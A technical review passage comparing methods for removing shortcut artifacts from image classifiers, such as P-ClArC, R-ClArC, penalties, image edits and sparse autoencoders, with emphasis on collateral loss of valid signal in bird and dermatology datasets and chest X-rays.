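In 2024, Bareeva and colleagues tested P-ClArC, the projection that resets an image's activations along an artifact's direction to the average for artifact-free images. For several artifacts at once, the formula becomes

*h*(*a*) = *a* − *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ(*a* − *z*),

where the columns of *V* are the artifacts' directions and *z* is the average activation over images with none of the artifacts. The factor (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹ prevents the formula from subtracting twice whatever two directions share. The projection changes every image, and the layers after it keep their old weights.

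Two of the datasets came from FunnyBirds, a program that renders birds from interchangeable parts. In the two-species test, the researchers put a green box into a third of the training pictures of species A and relabelled those pictures as species B. In the ten-species test, they placed up to ten kinds of object in half of the training pictures of one species. That species differed from three others only in its beak, which encouraged the networks to use the objects instead. The last dataset was ISIC 2019, which contains real plasters, skin markers and light reflections.

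The table shows the effect of P-ClArC on three networks trained on ISIC 2019, in per cent. The last column measures how much the networks rely on the artifacts. A method traces each prediction back to the pixels, and the column gives the share that falls on the artifact.

| Network | Accuracy, clean images | F1, clean images | Share of prediction traced to artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 → 61.0 | 79.4 → 21.5 | 9.1 → 8.2 |
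| VGG16 | 79.5 → 63.8 | 73.2 → 30.9 | 18.3 → 15.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 → 51.5 | 82.0 → 8.5 | 11.2 → 9.9 |

Clean accuracy fell by 16 to 34 points, while measured reliance on the artifacts fell by less than a fifth. The networks could no longer use the absence of a plaster as a sign of disease, but this can explain little of the drop in accuracy. The collection has 25,331 images, and the scores on test images with a real artifact are consistent with a set of only 56, so the absence of an artifact carried almost no information about disease. Either the networks lost other features, or their unchanged later layers no longer worked properly on the edited activations.

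Bareeva and colleagues also pasted reflections onto every test image. On these images, P-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, so it removed a real dependence on the reflections. But it lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 50.1% to 45.1% and EfficientNet-B0's from 57.9% to 51.7%.

The rendered birds show that a high score on artifact images can be misleading. Before correction, ResNet18 correctly classified only 12.1% of the species A birds with a box beside them. P-ClArC raised this to 100%, but accuracy on clean birds dropped from 98.8% to 40.1%, with an F1 of 28.6%. A network that predicts "A" for every picture would get exactly these scores if 67 of the 167 clean test birds belonged to species A. VGG16's scores fit a network that always predicts "B", so neither network could tell the two species apart after correction.

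Training can entangle an artifact with core features that have nothing in common with it except the label. In ResNet18, clean images of species B scored high along the green box's direction, even though a green box looks nothing like a bird. The network had learned to give the same answer for both, and its activations for them had become similar. Entanglement between "reflection" and pale skin might be expected from appearance alone, since both are bright patches.

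With ten species and ten objects to suppress, clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 3.6% for ResNet18 and from 91.8% to 4.6% for VGG16, both below the 10% expected from guessing. In EfficientNet-B0, the cosine similarity between an object's direction and a species' average direction reached 0.90. Suppressing each additional object deletes another direction, and VGG16's accuracy fell as more objects were suppressed.

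A toy example in Bareeva and colleagues' supplement shows how suppression can damage a class that never contained the artifact. Each image is a list of three numbers. Clean images of class 1 lie around (0, 8, 0), and images of class 2 around (6, 1, 1). Two artifacts occur only in class 1. One moves images to around (1, 8, 8), and the other to around (1, 1, 8). The second artifact lowers the middle number from 8 to 1, which is also the value for class 2. If the artifact directions run from the clean class 1 average to each artifact's average, the projection that suppresses them moves the centre of class 2 to about (5.8, 8, −0.7). The two classes then have the same middle number and still differ in the first, but the network's boundary depended on both numbers, and many class 2 images ended up on the wrong side.

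### Correcting only some images

R-ClArC, which Bareeva and colleagues proposed as a remedy, applies the projection only when certain conditions hold. The network first processes the image as usual. A rule then selects the artifacts to remove, and the projection uses only their directions. If no artifacts are selected, the activations stay the same. One rule removes an artifact when the network has predicted a class associated with it. Another removes an artifact when a linear detector for it gives a positive result. A stricter rule requires both conditions.

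On clean skin images, the stricter version brought accuracy back to 83.0% for ResNet18, 79.2% for VGG16 and 84.4% for EfficientNet-B0, all within one percentage point of the uncorrected networks' accuracy. Much of this recovery is automatic, because the correction cannot damage images it isn't applied to. Testing whether R-ClArC also removes the shortcut requires images with artifacts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the green box, again with both conditions.

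| Network | Clean: original | Clean: P-ClArC | Clean: R-ClArC | Box: original | Box: P-ClArC | Box: R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 97.6 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

The method worked as intended only in ResNet18. The other two networks kept their clean accuracy, but the box caused errors as often as before. In VGG16, the share of the prediction attributed to the box still fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, so this share can halve while accuracy on the affected images does not improve.

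Clean accuracy also depends on the rule for when to apply the correction. For ResNet18, correcting whenever the network predicted species B left clean accuracy at 40.1%, because the rule also applied to every genuine example of species B.

A detector can also miss the artifact. The detectors for the skin images were 92% to 100% accurate on held-out images, but the pasted reflections may have been harder to detect. VGG16's accuracy on the images with pasted reflections was 56.8% when P-ClArC corrected all of them, but only 27.4% with R-ClArC under both conditions. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such gaps to corrections that failed to trigger.

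When the correction does trigger, it applies the same projection as before, with the same side effects. In the ten-species test, EfficientNet-B0 originally recognised 97.0% of the birds that had objects around them. R-ClArC reduced this to 1.5%. The network had scored 86.6% on clean pictures, where no objects could help it, so losing the shortcut should have reduced accuracy far less. On the 56 skin images with real artifacts, the same network's correct answers fell from 47 to 34 with P-ClArC and to 33 with R-ClArC. That loss is harder to interpret, since plasters mostly appear beside ordinary moles and may have helped the network classify those images correctly.

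R-ClArC therefore suits rare artifacts that a detector can find reliably. In a clinic that puts a ruler in every photograph, it would correct nearly every image and offer little more protection than P-ClArC.

### Better directions

A poor estimate of the artifact's direction adds to the damage. In *From Hope to Safety* (2024), Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues planted a hidden message in the pixel values of skin images, extra brightness in hand X-rays and a timestamp in everyday photographs. They compared estimated directions with the average change that each artifact caused in VGG16's activations. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 when they estimated the direction from the mean difference and below 0.6 when they used the weights of linear classifiers.

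Even an accurate direction may overlap with another concept's. Erogullari and colleagues tested whether their penalty on overlapping directions reduces the damage. They trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, with a timestamp in 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. To find the directions, they added this term to the usual loss:

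α‖*W* ⊙ (*CC*ᵀ − *I*)‖².

The rows of *C* are the concept directions, so *CC*ᵀ contains the cosines between them. Subtracting the identity matrix *I* leaves all zeros only if the directions are all at right angles to each other. ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, so *W* can give some pairs more weight, and α sets the strength of the whole penalty.

With ordinary directions, P-ClArC only slightly improved the network on images with a timestamp and made it much worse on clean ones. With the new directions, the network did well on both. The heatmap for the ordinary timestamp direction also highlighted the white box, while the heatmap for the new direction concentrated on the timestamp.

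This is good evidence that overlap between directions caused the collateral loss, but the experiment was a fairly easy case. The penalty protects only labelled concepts, and the researchers had labels for 40 facial attributes as well as for the timestamp and box. A timestamp also has no natural link to hair colour. When concepts are naturally related, forcing their directions apart can make those directions less accurate. In the same kind of network, the penalty improved the direction for "pale skin" but worsened the one for "young".

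### Comparing methods on scarce data

P-ClArC did much better in a later comparison. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five corrections on nine versions of five image datasets. All but one of the datasets had only 800 training images, with just eight in each rare subgroup. The methods were:

- DFR, which retrains the final layer on equal numbers from each subgroup
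- Group DRO, which gives more weight during training to subgroups with high loss
- P-ClArC, followed by further training of the layers after the projection
- RR-ClArC, a method by Dreyer and colleagues that penalises the network if its output changes when activations move along the artifact's direction
- CFKD, which edits each image until the network changes its answer, then adds the edited image to the training set under its old label if a teacher judges that only the cue has changed

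The table shows percentage accuracy for six of the nine versions, averaged over the four subgroups with equal weight. The cue was linked to one class in "one rare subgroup" and to both classes in "two rare subgroups".

| Task and cue | Original | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (two rare subgroups) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
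| Smile; watermark opacity (two) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; sex (two) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast (two) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast (one) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

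P-ClArC raised the average on all nine versions. Delzer and Bender retrained the later layers, which lets a network adapt to the changed activations, and they searched for the best layer at which to project. For the squares, the best position was right after the first convolutional layer. For one of the hair colour tasks, the three deepest positions gave the lowest accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues had always projected after the last convolutional layer and left the later weights unchanged. Either difference could explain why Delzer and Bender found so much less damage, but so could their simpler tasks, which had two classes and one cue each.

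These averages combine gains and losses, so they can rise while a correction destroys valid signal. For the squares, Delzer and Bender could map each network's answers over every combination of foreground and background. Group DRO improved accuracy on the rare combinations but reduced it on some common ones. P-ClArC improved accuracy on the rare combinations without this loss. On the tissue images with one rare subgroup, CFKD left the average unchanged at 75.4% but lowered accuracy in the worst subgroup from 42.1% to 36.2%.

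CFKD had the best average on six of the nine versions, but only CFKD had a teacher, a network trained on data without the shortcut that stood in for a human expert. The comparison also favours methods that need little tuning, because the validation sets contained only two images from each rare subgroup. On the follicles, Delzer and Bender's procedure selected a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test images, although a version with a differently estimated direction would have scored 81.1%. They did not test R-ClArC.

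### Penalties that shrink the core features

A simple alternative to finding a direction is to penalise large weights and rely on the penalty to remove the shortcut. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies when this works. In its setting, experts have named some of the features that cause the label. The model's other features come from a pretrained network, which mixes the remaining causal features with shortcuts. The penalty applies only to this mixture, because nobody knows which features in it are valid.

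Suppose the label is twice a causal feature, and a shortcut equals that feature throughout the training data. Any two weights on them that sum to 2 fit the data perfectly. Among these, a penalty on squared weights is smallest when both are 1, as with the minimum-norm solution in Khani and Liang's example, so the shortcut gets half of the causal feature's weight. When the shortcut no longer matches the feature in new data, the model loses half of its valid signal and gains an equal amount of noise.

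A penalty on the absolute values of the weights can do worse. For example, the label might be the sum of two causal features, and the shortcut might equal that sum. A weight of 1 on the shortcut then incurs half the penalty of a weight of 1 on each feature, so the fitted model uses only the shortcut and drops both causal features.

Hong and colleagues confirmed this pattern on synthetic data where they knew the true weights. When the shortcut correlated only with the named features, every penalty they tried removed it. When it correlated with the unnamed ones, the standard penalties failed, and some increased the model's dependence on the shortcut. A penalty scaled by each feature's estimated causal effect still worked. However, the researchers had set these effects themselves, using 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so the method did not have to identify the shortcut.

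In an experiment that added colours to handwritten digits as a shortcut, the right penalty strength removed the shortcut without harming prediction. On a text task, every penalty strength that reduced reliance on the shortcut also made the predictions worse. A penalty on weights cannot separate a valid feature from a shortcut that carries the same information in the training data. The more strongly the two are correlated, the more valid signal the penalty removes along with the shortcut.

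### Edits that change more than the cue

Editing the training images avoids this problem if the edits change only the shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) examined what happens when they change something else too. Image generators increasingly make these edits, and a second model checks that each edit has preserved the object. The second model sometimes accepts an edit that has changed the object, and the image keeps its old label.

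Alavi pasted real birds onto land and water backgrounds and added a watermark that agreed with the label in 90% of the images. Replacing the backgrounds at random raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 66.5% to 93.4%. Alavi then included faulty edits, which swapped the bird for one of the other class but kept the label. When these made up 5% of the edits, accuracy in the worst subgroup fell to 63.4%.

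So few errors can do so much damage because the edits left the watermark unchanged. In a faulty image, the bird doesn't match the label and the background is random, but the watermark usually still matches the label. Training on such images teaches the network to rely on the watermark more than the bird. In a test on images where the bird and watermark indicated different classes, the share that the network classified by the bird dropped from 90% to 18%.

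Alavi derived the share of faulty edits that a simple linear model can tolerate. If the bird always matches the label in the original images and only the watermark remains, the limit is one minus the watermark's reliability, or 10%. Above this rate, the bird predicts the label less reliably than the watermark does. If the edits cover the watermark too, the limit is 50%. The real network failed at lower rates. Alavi then adjusted the formula because only 21% of the images belonged to the smaller class, which gave limits of 3% and 21%. These match the results, although Alavi made the adjustment after seeing them.

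In Alavi's procedure, checking a sample of edits by hand raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 85.6% to 98.2%. The check covered 50 edits of each kind and led to the rejection of bird swaps, because all 50 were faulty. Edits from an image generator damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from land to water or the reverse.

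Even perfect edits can lower accuracy for some subgroups if they cover only one of two shortcuts. In the linear model, each cue adds or subtracts a fixed weight. Suppose the bird has a weight of 1.5, and the background and watermark have 2 each. A bird on the wrong background but with the right watermark gets 1.5 − 2 + 2 = 1.5, so the model classifies it correctly. After a correction for the watermark, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the model gets it wrong. The weights of the bird and background haven't changed, but the watermark no longer offsets the misleading background.

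The effect was milder in the real photographs. Correcting for the watermark alone lowered accuracy on birds with only a mismatched background from 91.9% to 86.2%, and correcting for the background alone lowered accuracy on birds with only a mismatched watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. These drops depended on the uncorrected shortcut and disappeared once the edits covered both. Someone testing one artifact at a time could mistake them for damage to the network's representation of birds.

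### A correction that raised average accuracy

A shortcut can be removed without substantial loss. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues corrected trained networks without retraining them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them near zero, and then to reconstruct the activations from that list. Each number is meant to represent a single feature, even if the original units mix several. The researchers measured how strongly each number correlated with the presence of the shortcut, set the most strongly correlated 1% to zero, and passed the reconstructed activations to the network's original final layer.

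The table gives accuracy in per cent with 25 labelled images from each subgroup. The shortcut was the background in Waterbirds and a coloured plaster in the skin images.

| Dataset and network | Worst subgroup | Average over subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 → 83.3 | 82.7 → 90.8 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 → 41.2 | 66.8 → 70.5 |
| Skin images, ResNet50 | 33.5 → 74.9 | 71.6 → 83.0 |
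| Skin images, AlexNet | 38.6 → 52.8 | 74.2 → 78.5 |

The researchers' choice of labelled images probably helped. They used 25 from each subgroup, so half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds were on water, and a number that represented only the bird would not correlate with the background. This avoids a problem with biased data, where the estimated direction of an artifact tilts toward the label. The method worked about as well for ResNet50 when all the labelled images came from a single class, so that the label could not vary.

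A higher average doesn't rule out some loss of valid signal. Ahsan and colleagues tested on 100 images from each subgroup, so the shortcut carried no information about the label and any reliance on it lowered the original score. The higher average shows only that removing this reliance helped more than any loss of core features hurt. Separate scores for birds on matching backgrounds would reveal more, because the original network did best on those.

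ResNet50's accuracy on Waterbirds stayed almost flat until the researchers had set more than 70% of the numbers to zero. The numbers least correlated with the background must therefore have contained the information about the birds. AlexNet's average rose less than half as much on the same task, and its worst subgroup reached only 41.2%, compared with 58.4% after retraining the final layer. Whether zeroing works therefore depends on how the network represents the bird and background.

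### Legitimate signal in a planted cue

Planted artifacts are good for revealing damage to other features, because nothing else about the object depends on them. For the same reason, they reveal little about what a model loses when the removed cue was itself useful. Unlike a green box in a bird photo, which is unrelated to the bird's anatomy, a real ruler beside a lesion shows the lesion's size. If an experiment used rulers pasted in at a random scale, a model that ignored them would be scored as a complete success, even though in a clinic it would be unable to use a ruler to judge a lesion's size.

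A planted cue can still provide evidence that the core features do not. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs on small images and planted four cues, such as a corner patch and a colour tint, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. The network was 99.2% accurate on test images with the same associations, but accuracy based on the animals alone was only about 73%. Correcting for the cues lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points in subgroups where the theory had predicted no change. In these images, the cues that still agreed with the label had been making up for animals the network could not recognise.

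An experimenter can stipulate that the corner patch will stop tracking the label, which makes all 8.5 points artifact-dependent, but can't do the same for a natural cue. Delzer and Bender used a follicle dataset in which most growing follicles are large and most immature ones are small. They treated size as a shortcut because pathologists judge maturity by the layers of cells. But size alone would classify about 82% of the follicles correctly. Averaging over four equally weighted subgroups reduces that figure to about 50%, so a model gains nothing on this score by using size, even if the association holds in every laboratory that will use the model.

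## Skin and chest images: rulers, ink and surrounding tissue

Researchers did not add the artifacts in a medical archive, so they have to count how often each one appears with each diagnosis. In public collections of skin images, rulers are only slightly more common beside malignant lesions, even though they have become the standard example of a medical shortcut. Different networks also respond to rulers in opposite ways.

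### The ruler claim and the counts

The claim that a network treated rulers as a sign of cancer seems to come from an interview in The Daily Beast with Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist who had helped train a network on 129,000 images of skin lesions. The article gives no counts of rulers and describes no test of their effect. A later medical review, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, presents Novoa's remark as the result of "one study".

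Bissoto and colleagues checked such claims against their hand-labelled images and found that dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches each correlated only modestly with malignancy. Networks may still combine several weak cues into a strong one, but Bissoto and colleagues think it more likely that the networks use cues that are hard for people to see, such as slight differences between cameras.

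Two later studies counted artifacts in samples with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions: *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022) and *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2023). The table shows their combined counts and the correlations calculated from them.

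| Artifact | Benign (2,001 images) | Malignant (2,000 images) | Correlation with malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark frame or corners | 5.2% | 26.1% | 0.29 |
| Ruler | 21.1% | 29.3% | 0.09 |
| Hair | 47.9% | 43.4% | −0.04 |
| Other, including ink, gel and patches | 21.3% | 40.9% | 0.21 |

If 2% of a clinic's lesions were malignant and artifacts appeared at these rates, a lesion would have a 2.8% chance of being malignant if its image contained a ruler and a 9.3% chance if it contained a frame. The 2023 article nevertheless describes rulers as associated with benign lesions, citing the 2022 article. But rulers were also more common in malignant images in the 2022 article, appearing in 28.7% of them and 21.1% of benign ones.

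Such figures also depend on what annotators count as a ruler. *ICON decomposition* (2026) labels a ruler in 260 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found rulers in 3,445, and Yousefzadeh and colleagues set aside 5,704. An auditor who relied on the smallest set of labels would treat thousands of images with rulers as clean. Wegley and colleagues also found ink in 621 images and dark corners in 9,187. They don't break these counts down by diagnosis, but their masks carry the original file names, so other researchers can match the masks to the diagnoses.

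### What a pasted ruler does

Rulers may be described as benign because of how networks respond to them. Mikołajczyk and colleagues pasted five rulers, one at a time, into 7,530 test images. On average, a ruler changed 76 predictions from malignant to benign and 5 from benign to malignant.

This doesn't show that the network had learned to associate rulers with benign lesions. Short hair was about equally common in both classes, yet pasting it in changed 67 predictions from malignant to benign and 10 the other way. Any clutter that hides part of the lesion may have this effect, because a network with less evidence may predict the more common diagnosis. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than six to one in the test set.

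A commercial network made the opposite error. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues added scale bars of six designs to photographs of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Four of the designs lowered the network's specificity from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%, so with at least one design it classified every mole as a melanoma. Sensitivity did not change significantly.

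Winkler and colleagues also measured the AUC, the chance that a network scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one (100% is perfect and 50% is guessing). The AUC fell significantly for only two designs. With the others, the bar may mainly have raised all the scores, which a different threshold could correct, but 23 melanomas are too few to be sure.

### Clinics and cameras

The association between rulers and malignancy can change direction when researchers pool images from several clinics. For example, a hospital may use rulers only for worrying lesions, while the camera at a screening clinic adds a scale to most pictures.

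| Source | Images with a ruler | Malignant | Images without | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 100 | 40% | 900 | 20% |
| Screening clinic | 900 | 4% | 100 | 2% |
| Both | 1,000 | 7.6% | 1,000 | 18.2% |

In this invented example, the risk within each clinic is twice as high for images with a ruler as for those without one. In the pooled data it is less than half as high, because there a ruler mostly indicates that the image came from the screening clinic. A correction that removes the average difference between images with and without a ruler would also remove differences between the two clinics' patients. Estimating the ruler's direction separately within each clinic avoids this.

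ISIC 2019 combines images from several international centres, so such effects are plausible there. Equipment may act as a similar clue in chest X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tests a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on the PadChest collection. The AUC was 87.5% overall, but 85.2% on images from one manufacturer's machines and 80.1% on images from another's. The overall figure can exceed both only if the classifier ranks patients more accurately across manufacturers than within them, as it would if it used the machine as a clue. However, the collection has few positive cases, and the confidence intervals are wide.

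### Size in pixels and in millimetres

A lesion 300 pixels wide measures 5 mm if the photograph has 60 pixels per millimetre and 7.5 mm if it has 40. Only the second measurement exceeds 6 mm, the size above which dermatologists worry. Bissoto and colleagues note that size is a valid sign, but that photographers follow no guideline that would make it comparable between images.

Yousefzadeh and colleagues taught a network to read the scale from a ruler by pasting rulers of known scale into images without one. The network's estimate was off by 1.5 pixels per millimetre on average. At 40 pixels per millimetre, that error would cause a 7.5 mm length to be measured as 7.2 or 7.8 mm. The root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 6.6 pixels per millimetre, so some errors were much larger.

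An ordinary classifier gets no such training, and detecting a ruler is easier than reading it. Nobody has shown how much of a standard skin classifier's accuracy comes from measuring lesions with rulers. GraphDerm's gain doesn't settle this, partly because Yousefzadeh and colleagues also used each image's source dataset as an input, which may itself be a shortcut.

*CAMEO* (2026) treats the rulers in one collection as "diagnostically irrelevant" from the outset. The method locates lesions from a map of the pixels that influenced a classifier, and suppresses the ruler by setting the top 30% of the rightmost 40% of the map to zero. This removes 12% of the frame, including any part of a lesion that extends into that upper-right area.

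### Replacing the skin around the lesion

Bissoto and colleagues tested a much broader correction. They averaged all the training images pixel by pixel, then replaced everything outside each lesion with the matching part of this average, so that every training and test image had the same uninformative background. They trained on ISIC 2018 images and tested on held-out ISIC images and on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases. They also repeated the experiment with the lesion hidden in various ways. The table gives the AUC in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

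| Lesion | ISIC, original background | ISIC, average background | Atlas, original background | Atlas, average background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 86.3 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| Blacked out | 77.3 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| Under a black box | 77.1 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| Under a box covering at least 70% of the image | 71.1 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 64.1 |

With the lesion visible, replacing the background lowered the AUC by 4.8 points on ISIC and 6.4 on the Atlas. The drop on the Atlas suggests that the background provided more than shortcuts specific to ISIC.

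Bissoto and colleagues think the surrounding skin may contain diagnostic information, so they look for a more selective correction than discarding the whole background.

Imperfect masks may also have damaged the lesion itself. A mask that runs slightly inside the lesion's edge deletes part of the border, and an irregular border is one of the signs of melanoma. The ISIC images came with masks, but for the Atlas the researchers had to use masks drawn by another network. Mask errors may explain why performance fell more on the Atlas, but they explain the drop on ISIC less well. Even an exact mask hides how the lesion fades into the surrounding skin.

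Or the two collections may share a bias. The Atlas has no patches or gel borders, so these can't have caused the loss there, but dark corners, hair, rulers and ink occur in both collections. A network trained on ISIC to detect dark corners scored 86.0% on the Atlas, so at least that cue looks similar in both.

These results can't separate the three explanations. They don't set an upper limit on the loss of valid signal, because removing misleading ISIC shortcuts may have raised the Atlas score and hidden part of the damage. Researchers could test this more sharply with the masks from Wegley and colleagues by replacing only the artifacts, then replacing equally large areas of plain skin, and comparing the two losses.

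In the third row of the table, with a box over the lesion and an average background, only the box's position, shape and size remain, yet the AUC on ISIC was still 67.0%. Bissoto and colleagues found that networks trained on boxed images grouped lesions by size and position. Size in pixels therefore seems to carry some information without a ruler, but part of it may reflect how closely photographers zoom in on different lesions.

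An experiment with ink suggests that a network can classify lesions without the surrounding skin, at least when the lesions are easy. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin with violet ink. A commercial network gave 17 false positives on the unmarked moles and 58 on the marked ones. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the images by hand, it gave only 3 and still detected every melanoma. The AUC was 96.9% without ink, 92.2% with ink and 99.3% after cropping.

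Cropping therefore did more than undo the effect of the ink, perhaps by removing other misleading cues or showing the network the lesion in more detail. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) write in *Skin Deep Unlearning* that an experienced dermatologist must do the cropping to avoid losing important information.

Removing an artifact loses the least valid signal when the artifact lies away from the evidence. Health Imaging's *X-ray markers may skew AI's ability to interpret extremity radiographs* reports on a study of 40,561 arm X-rays bearing the initials of the technologists who took them. The markers alone predicted abnormalities with an AUC of 64%, but covering the initials raised the AUC of the full images from 84% to 86%.

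### Training a network to ignore artifacts

Bissoto and colleagues also tried to remove the artifacts from a network's activations. They used Learning Not to Learn, which trains the network's early layers against seven adversaries, one for each artifact. They trained and tested the network on their trap set, whose test images reverse the links between artifacts and diagnosis. They also tested it on the Atlas, without this manipulation. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

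| Network | Correction | Trap set | Atlas, dermoscopic images | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| ResNet18 | Average background | 62.4 | 70.5 | – |
| ResNet18 | Learning Not to Learn | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |
| Inceptionv4 | None | 52.6 | 78.5 | 63.4 |
| Inceptionv4 | Average background | 55.8 | 72.4 | – |

In ResNet18, the adversaries improved all three scores, so any collateral loss was smaller than the benefit. But the network still did little better than guessing on the trap set. Replacing the background helped more on that set but lowered the score on the Atlas. Larger datasets and stronger adversaries did not help. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that current methods were not ready for skin images.

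Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that combining seven adversaries makes it impossible to tell which helped or did harm. They tested one artifact at a time and compared Learning Not to Learn, Turning a Blind Eye, and a hybrid of the two. Turning a Blind Eye pushes the adversary's answer towards an even split. To create a strong shortcut, they removed benign images with ink from the training data and duplicated malignant images with ink up to a set number of times. They did the same for rulers in a separate training set. The test images were the 130 lesions from the ink experiment, with and without the artifact.

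| Correction | No ink | Ink | No ruler | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 90.2 | 99.9 | 83.1 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 99.1 | 95.7 | 99.7 | 87.4 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 99.8 | 91.7 | 99.2 | 93.8 |
| Hybrid | 99.8 | 94.9 | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Every correction raised the AUC on images with the artifact, while the AUC on images without it hardly changed. This is weak evidence that nothing valuable was lost, because these lesions are easy to classify. At an AUC of 99.9%, the network ranks only two or three of the 2,461 pairs of a melanoma and a mole in the wrong order. It could lose a feature that matters for difficult lesions and still get these right. The rulers were also digital overlays on existing photographs, so the test can't show whether the network had used real rulers to judge size.

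In a second experiment, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained networks to ignore the camera and tested them on more difficult images. They identified the camera from the image's dimensions and tried five networks on five test sets. Learning Not to Learn lowered the AUC in 15 of the 25 combinations, the hybrid in 9 and Turning a Blind Eye in 7. Turning a Blind Eye lowered all five scores for ResNet-101 but none for EfficientNet-B3. Some test sets were small (two had only 20 malignant lesions each), so a few of these changes may be due to chance. Removing information about the camera may also have removed some valid signal, since clinics differ in both their cameras and their patients.

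### Pasting artifacts in at random

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues took the opposite approach and pasted frames or rulers into training images at random, so that neither would predict the diagnosis as well as before. The table compares ordinary training with training in which each image had a 50% chance of receiving the artifact. The middle column shows the share of test predictions that changed when the researchers added the artifact to the image.

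| Network and artifact | Predictions changed by the artifact | F1 on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, frame | 25.6% → 0.7% | 88.2 → 88.2 |
| EfficientNet-B2, frame | 6.7% → 4.1% | 86.6 → 79.1 |
| Vision Transformer, frame | 66.6% → 2.1% | 88.9 → 90.2 |
| DenseNet121, ruler | 1.9% → 1.2% | 89.6 → 88.9 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ruler | 2.3% → 2.1% | 87.9 → 89.0 |
| Vision Transformer, ruler | 2.5% → 0.5% | 88.9 → 80.3 |

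The article describes the increase in error as negligible, which fits four of the six rows. In the other two, F1 fell by 7.5 and 8.6 points. The unaltered images still contained their natural frames and rulers, so some of the lost performance could have depended on those artifacts. If so, the Vision Transformer should have lost most from the correction for frames, on which it had depended heavily, but its score rose. Its large loss followed the correction for rulers, which had barely affected its predictions. That loss is more likely to come from damage to other features or from unstable training. Ordinary variation between runs seems too small to explain it, since DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 each had two uncorrected scores that differed by less than 1.5 points.

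Recent dermatology papers rarely report how much a correction reduces accuracy on lesions without the artifact. *S²COPE* (2026) uses automatically discovered concepts to find and discard training images with coloured patches, which accompany benign lesions. The researchers then pasted patches beside malignant lesions that the model had classified correctly. The patch caused an error in 74.9% of cases before filtering and 59.9% after. This measure leaves out lesions that the filtered model misses even without a patch, so it can't show whether filtering reduced accuracy on clean images. The tests of R-ClArC on ISIC 2019 did include accuracy on clean images.

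### Chest drains and the empty cell

A chest drain, or chest tube, shows up on X-rays taken after treatment, so a model that detects the drain recognises patients who have already been diagnosed. Such a model is of little use for undiagnosed patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Several studies have found that models detect pneumothorax better when the patient has a chest drain. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, which did poorly on pneumothorax without a drain and better as the share of patients with drains rose. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), linear classifiers on the activations of several medical models mostly did well on small pneumothoraces with a drain. Without one, they did no better than guessing. Because the comparison included only small pneumothoraces,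 the difference is less likely to come from how visible the collapse was. When the models had to trace the pneumothorax's outline, which a drain doesn't reveal, they did poorly in both groups.

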